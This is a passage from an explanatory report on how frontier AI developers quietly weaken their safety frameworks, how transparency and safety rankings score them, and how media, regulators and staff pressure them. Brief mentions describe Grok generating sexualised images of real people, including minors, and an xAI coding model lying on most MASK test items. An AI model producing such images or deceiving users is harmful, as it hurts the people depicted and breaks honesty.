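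Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn about the changes from the company's own announcement or list of revisions. Eight of the 12 revisions came with an announcement or list, and those eight contained 392 substantial changes, this time including new commitments. Companies did not clearly announce 252 of the changes, or 64%. They mentioned the general subject of 134 without explaining what had changed or in which direction, and left out the other 118. They failed to clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

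The next table breaks down Zhu's counts by developer. The share that became weaker excludes new commitments, and the share not clearly announced includes them.

| Developer | Revisions compared | Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | Substantial changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 94% | 57% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 88% | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 73% | 71% |
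| Microsoft | 1 | 69% | 86% |
| xAI | 4 | 65% | No announcements or lists of changes |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59% | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 46% | 67% |

OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest-scoring frameworks but also the largest shares of changes for the worse, perhaps because they had promised more and so had more to take back. xAI never explained any of its four revisions, so Zhu left it out of the 64% figure for unannounced changes. Counting all of xAI's changes as unannounced would raise that figure to 71%.

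Naver is the only lesser-known developer in the table, and it sits near the middle on both measures. The comparison is rough because Naver's 2024 framework is public only as a short summary. G42, Cohere and Magic have never issued a second version of their frameworks, and neither have Amazon or Nvidia. These companies haven't weakened their promises, but they also haven't updated them since early 2025, while their models have changed a great deal.

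Some of the unannounced changes were important. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an altered copy under the same version number. It had deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models covered, so the framework no longer applied to a model that only equalled the best available, although the Seoul commitments define frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving governments and outside researchers access to its models for testing, and kept only the option of testing by third parties. OpenAI did not include this change in its 12-item list of changes.

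In September 2025 Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The old version gave doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an example, while the new one referred only to "historical rates".

Zhu relied heavily on Claude models, which helped make the first judgements and carried out the checks. No second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% is less certain than the finding that most changes were for the worse. Using Claude could also have favoured its maker, Anthropic, although Anthropic's results are unflattering. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Employees who write a list of changes may describe the additions they worked on and forget the rest.

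### How four companies weakened their promises to pause

A promise to pause is the hardest one in any framework to keep, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. The institute has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risks, as Axios noted, but anyone can check this criticism against the companies' documents.

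Anthropic moved furthest from its original commitment. In September 2023 it committed to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no announcement of that change. It kept a narrower promise to pause training if its security was inadequate.

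In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise too. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. This time it explained at length that it wanted commitments one company could realistically keep alone, and argued that the industry had to deal with the larger risks together.

In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards depend partly on what other companies do. If a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI included this provision in its list of changes.

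Google DeepMind took a similar step in September 2025. When deciding whether to release a model, it can now consider how much the model would add to the risk competitors' models already pose. It said the revision strengthened its framework, and it described its approach as balancing safety with innovation. Its next revision, in April 2026, did strengthen ten existing commitments, but it weakened six.

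Meta's change is the hardest to judge. In April 2026 it changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and disclosed this in its list of changes. But under the old version, staff also had to reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta now needs strong evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to that level before it releases the model. It added 57 commitments in the same revision, so its framework as a whole did not clearly get weaker.

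Competition is the main reason for these changes. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all four companies belong, argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. This argument is serious because if one careful company stops and three others carry on, the careful company loses money and influence, and the dangerous technology still arrives at almost the same time.

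The objection is that every company can make the same argument at once. Suppose four developers each promise to be as careful as their rivals. If one lowers its standards, the other three may lower theirs to match, and each can truthfully say it added little to the existing risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry in this way.

These exceptions are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, and the text makes no exception for what competitors do. But it lets each company choose its own thresholds and revise its approach, so a company could claim that it had changed its thresholds and was still keeping its promise.

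In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said within days of each other that they supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers would take effect only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause.

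The institute found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so those companies had no such pledge to weaken. Publicity has not yet led the famous companies to restore what they removed. In July 2026 the institute was still asking Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes.

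## Do public rankings move the companies they rank?

Companies often weaken their published promises without announcing it, so outsiders notice only if someone keeps checking. To produce a ranking, researchers ask the same questions about a group of companies, publish the scores side by side, and check again a year or so later. They can also include developers that protesters have never targeted. Two rankings of AI developers have run for several editions.

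### How a ranking is meant to work

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can build on. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain how they produced the third edition.

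They began with 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company says what data it trained its main model on, how much computing power it used and which risks it tested for. In April 2025 they asked 23 companies to answer the questions in written reports within four to six weeks. Two researchers each scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

The researchers then privately sent each company its provisional score and gave it a week to start responding. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 questions, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, a small Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The researchers published the final scores in December.

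Each stage gives a company a reason to disclose more. During the private exchange, it can fill embarrassing gaps before anyone sees them. After publication, its customers and staff can compare it with its rivals. A company that did badly also knows roughly when the next edition will appear.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers scored ten companies from public information, and the average was 37 out of 100. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to write their own reports. Fourteen did so, and the average rose to 58.

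Much of that rise came from new information. On average, companies published something new on 16.6 questions, and several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Other points came from small clarifications, such as a statement that a company had not paid people to create training data.

The average score fell to 40.7 in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only seven of the 23 companies wrote reports, so participation fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers wrote reports for six others that they considered too important to leave out, and the rest received no score. Z.ai and Stability AI never replied, while Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI declined. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

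In this table, a dash means that the researchers did not score the company in the earlier year.

| Company | Score in 2023 | Change from 2024 to 2025 | Score in 2025 | Wrote its own report in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | +31 | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | – | +16 | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | Down by less than 10 | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | −5 | 46 | No |
| Google | 40 | −6 | 41 | Yes |
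| Amazon | 12 | −2 | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | −14 | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | No |
| Meta | 54 | −29 | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | No |
| Mistral | – | −37 | 18 | No |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | No |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | No |

Most of the 17-point fall in the average came from changes in the list of companies. The four newcomers, for example, averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six points.

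The questions also became harder. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. A company could once earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing any information.

Some companies withdrew information, however. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta still disclosed the type of chips it used but no longer the number, and it released Llama 4 without a technical report. Mistral's main model was open-weight in the 2024 edition but not in 2025, and the company's score on questions about data, computing and other inputs fell from 15 points to zero. Even AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data and energy it had used.

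The researchers have scored six companies in all three editions. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. The average for the six rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, almost entirely because of AI21 Labs. The other five averaged 38.0 in 2023 and 38.4 in 2025. The later questions were stricter, so these five may be disclosing somewhat more than they did in 2023, but they lost most of the gains they made in 2024.

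### Do large developers aim for the middle?

Five companies in the 2025 edition belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI took fourth to seventh place, and Meta came ninth, one point behind DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues suggest that these major companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The scores fit this fairly well. The five range from 31 to 46, while the other eight range from 14 to 95. Five companies picked at random from the 13 would all land in the middle seven only about once in 61 draws. Amazon's history fits too. It came last in 2023 with 12 points and had climbed to 41 a year later. Meta and OpenAI, which had been at the top, lost their lead.

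But the five companies could end up in the middle without caring about their rank. Their large policy departments write the usage rules and privacy policies that earn points, but they lose points by withholding technical details that might help competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points available for questions about data, computing and other inputs. Google told the researchers that exact computing figures could help rivals work out its methods.

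xAI shows that fame alone doesn't make a company avoid last place. Elon Musk is one of the best-known people in the world, and his company tied for the lowest score. Microsoft, the sixth Forum member, avoided a low score by declining to take part. That option isn't open to everyone, as Anthropic and xAI found when the researchers scored them anyway.

### Why do companies that sell to businesses score higher?

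The three highest scores went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. IBM is well known, but not for its AI models, and few people are likely to know the other two. All three sell their models to businesses, as does Amazon. These four companies averaged 68, compared with 29 for the other nine.

Wan and colleagues argue that business customers have more use for this information. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know where the training data came from. A person chatting with Meta AI is much less likely to ask. IBM advertises its openness and promises "enterprise-grade trust".

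The difference depends partly on how the researchers classified companies. They counted a company as selling to both businesses and consumers if it offered programmers access to its model and had an app in Google's store. That rule put Anthropic and Mistral in the mixed group, although both sell heavily to businesses. Moving them to the business group would lower that group's average to 56, still twice the average of the remaining seven.

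All four companies in the business group also wrote their own reports, which helps because a company knows things that outsiders can't find. Companies that wrote reports averaged 54 points, and those that didn't averaged 25. But Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote reports too and averaged only 36, so report-writing doesn't explain the whole gap. Amazon scored about the same as those three, which suggests selling to businesses isn't enough either.

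Secrecy may be worth less to the top scorers. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Developers that spend far more to compete at the frontier probably have more to lose by revealing how they work. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about how the company made it. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81 on the index, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also released their main models' weights, averaged 30. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) found a similar split when it applied 24 of the index's requirements on training to 41 releases. Releases that were only open-weight met an average of 5.2 requirements and at most ten. Open-source or reproducible releases met an average of 16.1 and at least 14.

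Wan and colleagues see the scores of AI21 Labs, Writer and IBM as evidence that an index can change companies. This is plausible, since about half of the points that AI21 Labs and Writer earned in 2024 came from information they had not published before, and IBM wrote nearly all its 2025 answers in the format of the researchers' examples. Some of IBM's 31-point gain may reflect a better understanding of what earns a point, although it answered six questions that no other company did.

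### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than disclosure. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk testing, harm already done and plans for controlling future systems. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the staff averaged their grades.

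The top grade is A+, worth 4.3 points. No company did better than a C+ in this edition or the previous one, in winter 2025.

| Developer | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
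| Alibaba | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Of the eight companies graded both times, one improved, four got worse and three kept the same grade. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral entered the index in last place. The institute's rules require at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, so a lesser-known developer can come under scrutiny without any campaigner choosing it. Microsoft, Amazon and Moonshot are not in the index.

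The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. The odds of this happening by chance are 1 in 126, but it doesn't show that the index improved them. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, and their answers give the experts more evidence to credit. Taking part in the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai, which answered and came fifth, scored only 0.01 points more than Alibaba, which did not answer and came sixth.

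xAI's fall has more than one possible explanation. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so the experts had less information. The institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and the experts gave xAI an F for current harms after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. xAI may have become less careful, less cooperative or both.

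Meta's rise also has several possible causes. The experts noticed that the company took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after its leadership changed. Meta published its fuller framework as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half the companies took part, compared with little or no interest at first. Participation suggests that companies care about their grades, but only Meta's published grade improved. Tegmark also has an interest in saying that the index works, and nobody outside the companies can check what happened in their internal discussions.

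Axios also noted that several of the experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. This could make the grades harsher, especially for companies that think the danger is exaggerated. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe, which tests opinion more than conduct.

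The experts' views probably don't explain the order, though. Every company from Meta down got an F for plans to control future systems, so leaving out that area would probably do little to lift Mistral, which also got an F in four of the other five areas. Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight developers, but it did badly on the Transparency Index too. The two indexes put the eight companies they both cover in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. DeepSeek is the main exception, since it discloses more about how it builds its models than about their safety.

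### What happens inside a ranked company?

Grades can't show whether executives changed anything because of a ranking, so it helps to ask the executives. An evaluator did this in 2018 for Ranking Digital Rights, an index of how large internet and telecoms companies treat privacy and free expression. The US State Department, one of the index's funders, had required the evaluation.

Fifteen of the 22 companies then in the index had discussed their provisional results with its staff. The evaluator interviewed representatives of 12 companies, 11 of them in the index, and eight said they had changed their published disclosures to follow the index's recommendations. This is unusually direct evidence, but the companies that agreed to talk were probably the most responsive. Even if all eight were in the index, they were only about a third of the companies in it.

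The evaluator also spoke to 14 campaign and advocacy organisations, which could have used low scores to put public pressure on companies. Some had quoted the scores to companies and found this made their complaints more credible. But seven had hardly used the index, though they knew about it and thought it relevant. Several found the data overwhelming, since each edition contained more than 10,000 separate scores. The companies that changed their disclosures may therefore have been responding mainly to the private exchange and to comparison with their rivals.

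The effect of rankings does not seem to have kept growing. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) assessed the largest technology companies for the first time in three years and found that they had stagnated and that some were becoming less transparent. Access Now, a digital-rights group, saw some significant improvements, but none of the 14 companies scored above 50 out of 100.

Access Now writes to the ranked companies to ask for specific changes. In 2022, only some of the 14 companies had replied, including Yahoo, Russia's VK and South Korea's Kakao, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now calls on 14 big tech companies* (2022). Those three are less famous than others on the list, such as Amazon, Google and Meta.

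A ranking also loses much of its force if nobody updates it, because developers have little reason to improve for an edition that may never appear. Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch, which scored developers on their safety work, as a solo project in 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that he expected someone else to fill the niche soon. One reader assumed the project was meant to put pressure on developers and said this would take some public attention. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index listed AI Lab Watch as last updated in September 2025.

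### Does better disclosure mean better practice?

The Transparency Index measures what companies publish. A developer earns a point for stating the level of risk it considers unacceptable, however high that level is. IBM scored 95 but has not published the full safety framework it promised in Seoul. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a low score on its own scorecard of developers' disclosures is not evidence of misconduct.

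A public index may have led some AI companies to disclose how they protect model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues found that at the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about this protection. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say the index itself prompted some of the new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the counts aren't directly comparable, and nobody tested whether the measures would prevent theft.

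A company can also have a good policy and still behave badly. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies in the AI Safety Index to have published a policy protecting employees who report wrongdoing. The experts thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies.

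The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify most of what companies report. Its grades for current harms come closest to measuring what companies do, because they draw on tests of the models and on known incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− for current harms, ahead of Meta's D−, although Meta did better on risk assessment and information sharing. The comparison is not entirely fair to Meta, because its grade also reflects harm to children on its platforms. A company with billions of users will have more incidents, and reporters will probably find more of them.

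## What has direct pressure won from the best-known developers?

In a direct campaign, unlike in a ranking, critics ask one company for one thing, so outsiders can compare the request with what the company did and when. Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all received such requests in 2025 and 2026. They met some within days and refused others outright. Several requests also had a law or a threatened lawsuit behind them, so it is harder to know how much the bad publicity achieved.

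### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. Under the Seoul commitments, it had promised to report on its models' abilities and risks and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing them. On 3 April the head of the Gemini product said there was no model card, a summary of how a model was built and tested, because the release was "experimental". But Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier, according to TIME.

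Journalists were the first to press Google. Fortune (2025) asked in April whether Google had submitted the model to American or British government testers, and Google did not answer directly. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its promises was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card's safety information "meager". On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that described specific tests and mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

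Google had published much of the missing information four months before the 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its word, but it had not named the testers. When TIME asked about the lawmakers' letter in August, Google said it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said the institute had received the model only after the public release.

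Google's answer is the clearest concession in the case. The company had avoided the question since April and answered it when a magazine was about to publish the letter. It gave up almost nothing by answering. The lawmakers had also asked for a clear definition of deployment and a timetable for future reports, but on those requests Google only defended its record in its statement to reporters.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, which it released on 18 November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the model's card. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) said the UK institute had received early access and again named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with the institute. But the chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear risks in Google's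 *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers only to "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader can't tell which evaluator reached which finding.

The improvement did not extend to every release. On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. Google's safety framework calls for a new risk assessment after a "material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked about one, Google replied that its assessment of the older Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start.

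Gallagher points out that the upgraded Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. That comparison exaggerates the change, because Google had already reported 45.1% for Deep Think in November. Still, Deep Think's score nearly doubled in three months, which is hard to call anything but a material increase.

By October 2026 Google was publishing far more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long and has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Google wrote that the rapid progress of frontier models called for "greater transparency and accountability to the public". The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but complained that many of the scores were impossible to interpret. Google also compared Argon with different older models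 on different tests, and thezvi thought this ensured that Argon always came out ahead.

Publicity probably explains why Google named its testers in August 2025. No British law required it to, and the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI that February. The fuller reports since then have several possible causes. California and New York passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union (EU) drew up a code of practice with similar obligations for companies that sign it. Google's rivals were changing too, although the lawmakers' letter was about Google. OpenAI had also been 22 days late with a safety report in early 2025, for a tool called Deep Research, but it published GPT-5's report on the day of the model's release that summer.

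### Grok and the undressed images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, which is built into the site, to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some images sexualised children.

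Governments demanded that X stop this, and they had the power to punish the company. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January. On 12 January Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X had complied with the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Britain's privacy regulator later opened a case too, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* by the law firm CMS. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content, according to *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* by RPC, another law firm.

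By 15 January, within three days of Ofcom's announcement, X had told the regulator that it had taken measures to prevent people from using the Grok account to create intimate images of others. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open.

The wording of X's concession suggests that legal force mattered more than shame. X said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A company worried mainly about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the change to those places, since the images were just as embarrassing elsewhere. The timing is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The images had circulated for more than two weeks before Ofcom acted, but press coverage and political criticism were also growing then.

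Publicity still helped to bring the regulator in, since Ofcom said it was responding to widespread reports. Pressure on X also had an unusual advantage because Ofcom could act without any law written for AI developers. The Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content, and Grok's images appeared on one. Ofcom would have had a weaker case against a company that only sold the same image model to programmers.

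Only repeated tests, not X's announcement about its product, could show how often Grok refused afterwards. The episode also counted against xAI in the AI Safety Index six months later.

### Japan's objections to Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a tool that makes videos from written instructions, on 30 September 2025. Characters from *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* soon appeared in users' clips. Under OpenAI's opt-out rule, copyright owners had to tell the company if they did not want people to use their characters. Studios and talent agencies warned their clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted copyright suits if the rule stayed in place, according to Cartoon Brew.

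In *Sora update #1*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised two changes. OpenAI would give copyright owners finer control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule Sora already applied to people's likenesses, and owners could forbid any use. It would also try to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. Altman singled out Japan's "remarkable creative output" for praise.

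Altman published the post on 4 October, according to The Decoder. Japan's Cabinet Office made its request on 6 October, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). The formal request therefore can't have caused the promise, although Altman's remark about Japan suggests he already knew about complaints from there. American studios and the prospect of lawsuits are a likelier explanation.

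The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said on television on 12 October that Japan had asked OpenAI to seek permission before using characters and to let copyright owners have content deleted. He added that owners needed a way to receive payment. According to The Japan Times (2025), Taira said OpenAI had complied on deletion. This was the easiest request to meet, and it was close to OpenAI's existing opt-out rule, which also left it to owners to object. Asking permission first would have removed many of the characters people wanted to use from the app.

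Japan's legal threat was mild. The Decoder reported that the government could invoke its AI Promotion Act, which lets the state investigate AI systems. OpenAI was still using the opt-out rule at the time. On 27 October several large Japanese companies, including Bandai Namco and Studio Ghibli, demanded that OpenAI stop training Sora 2 on their work, according to Synnistry's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Faces Backlash in Japan Over Copyright Abuse*. That would have cost much more than filtering out characters, since OpenAI might have had to retrain the model without the material.

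NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of dead public figures, including Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers, only after an outcry from their families' estates and an actors' union. Disney had more bargaining power. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes a deal in which Disney agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse to OpenAI and take a $1 billion stake in the company.

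None of these arrangements lasted, because OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* reports that the company cited a need to focus and growing demand for computing power. Forbes had estimated that user-requested videos cost OpenAI $15 million a day, and one executive had called the product "completely unsustainable", according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). The closure ended the copyright owners' problem with Sora, much as IBM's departure from face recognition ended complaints about the accuracy of its software. But the cost of running Sora explains the closure well enough without pressure from Japan.

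### Refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model whose hacking ability it rated "High". Critics read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against the model acting contrary to its users' or makers' intentions. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks.

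OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI says it has no robust test for this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on measures of independent work, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, found the framework's wording clear.

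This time a law supported the criticism, but its penalties are small. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. Under the decision rule described earlier, a fine that small would hardly affect OpenAI's choice even if the company were certain to pay it, because delaying a leading coding model could easily cost more.

OpenAI's defence resembles other companies' answers to similar criticism. Google called a model available to anyone "experimental". xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test, but a week after publishing it xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Each company accepted the rule in principle but argued that its model fell outside it. Such arguments are easy to make, and no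 independent body can settle them before the release.

Anthropic's critics made a much bigger demand, that it restore its promise to pause. Reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also asked the company to replace vague thresholds with numerical ones. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

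Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a less familiar reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding could force the company to stop while others continued. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but the concern is serious because a strict promise to stop can bias the tests that decide whether the company must do so.

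Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line, which would have removed the temptation to misjudge. But this would not have answered Kaplan's objection, because a pause would hurt the company just as much if an honest outside tester ordered it, and competitors would still gain. The institute's poor marks and the protests outside Anthropic's office do far less harm to the company than a pause would.

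### The resignations of autumn 2026

Some of the pressure in 2026 came from the companies' own staff. In September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Public attention to the subject surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as humans intend, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

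David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

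The resignations won attention and reassurance, but there is little sign that they changed either company's practice. OpenAI replied with a statement about its own controls, which is harder for outsiders to check than whether a model card is missing. Anthropic went ahead with its stock-market listing in November. In the same season, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to police the risks of their own systems, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Donald Trump hosted that meeting, so the accord is weak evidence that the resignations worked.

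Two or three months is a short time to judge by. Bengio's advice could hurt a developer if many people followed it, but those most likely to follow it already worry most about safety. If ten such researchers leave and the company hires ten who worry less, it will have as many staff as before but fewer internal critics. Whether leaving does more good than staying depends mainly on how hard the departing staff are to replace and whether anyone at the company was listening to them.

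### When the government pushes the other way

Being well known also exposes a developer to pressure to be less cautious. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

Anthropic went to court and got conflicting rulings. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals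 court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic had kept its position for more than half a year, although conceding would have been an easy way to protect its government business. It may have held out on principle, but it may also have wanted to keep researchers it had recruited by promising caution, some of whom could have left if it dropped its best-known limits under threat. In July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked Anthropic for stronger safeguards on military use, so the company was also under pressure to tighten the rules that the Pentagon was punishing it for having.

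The government got what it wanted much faster when it could give an order. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. AFP reports that the government has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release.

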